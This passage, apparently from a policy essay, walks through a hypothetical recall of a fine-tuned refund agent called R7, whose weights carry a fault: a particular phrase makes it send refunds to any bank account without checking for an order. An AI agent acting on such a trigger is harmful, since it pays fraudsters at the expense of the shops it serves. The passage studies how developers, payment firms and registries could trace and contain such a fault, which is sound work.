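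Recalling a released system would be harder. Suppose the software company that runs sales agents for 300 shops fine-tunes an open model to handle refunds and calls it R7. A month later, the company discovers that a particular phrase in a customer's message makes R7 send a refund to any bank account the customer names, without checking for an order. The company hosts R7 for 260 shops. The other 40 run it on their own computers, and six of those have fine-tuned it further. Someone has also posted a compressed copy online.

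1. The company finds out which versions have the fault. It tests R6 and the original open model, and both behave correctly, so the extra training for R7 must have caused the problem. If the original model had failed too, its developer would have had to issue a much wider recall.
2. The company publishes a notice with the hash of R7's weights and its system identifier.
3. It moves the 260 hosted shops back to R6. No shopkeeper has to do anything, so all of these agents are fixed the same afternoon. A car recall typically reaches about two-thirds of the cars.
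4. It emails the 40 shops that run their own copies. Suppose five of the addresses no longer work. A carmaker could look for a newer address in a state register, but no law required these shops to tell anyone that they were running R7.
5. It asks payment firms to refuse refunds from agents whose profiles list R7. This could stop a faulty agent even if its owner never opened the email.
6. It searches its logs for refunds that R7 has already sent to the wrong accounts. For the other 40 shops, it depends on whatever logs they kept.

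The recall gets less far with each kind of copy.

| Copies | Do they match the notice? | Can the company reach whoever runs them? | Can a payment firm recognise them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260 hosted by the company | Yes | It runs them itself | It doesn't need to |
| 34 unchanged, run by shops | Yes | Only if the customer list is up to date | Yes, if the profile lists R7 |
| 6 that shops have fine-tuned | Only if the shop recorded a link to R7 | Only if the customer list is up to date | Only if the profile includes that link |
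| Compressed copies from the internet | No, the hash is different | No | No |

The identifier is the weak point for the six fine-tuned versions, because a shop that trains a model on its own computer has to record the link to R7 itself. Fine-tuning might also have removed the fault, so the company should send those shops the test as well as the notice.

The compressed copies lack all three records. Their hash doesn't match, no register shows who is running them, and they have no permission that anyone could withdraw. A payment firm could still limit the damage by capping refunds from agents without a profile. If it set the cap at £50, a fraudster who knew the phrase could no longer take £600 at once, but an honest shop with a home-made agent would have to approve larger refunds by hand.

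Hadfield and colleagues' registry could help the company reach more of the shops without revealing who they are. The registry would search its profiles for R7, forward the notice to each principal, and tell the company only how many notices it had sent. In Britain, by contrast, DVLA gives carmakers the names and addresses. The registry would still miss any shop that had switched to R7 without updating its agent's profile.
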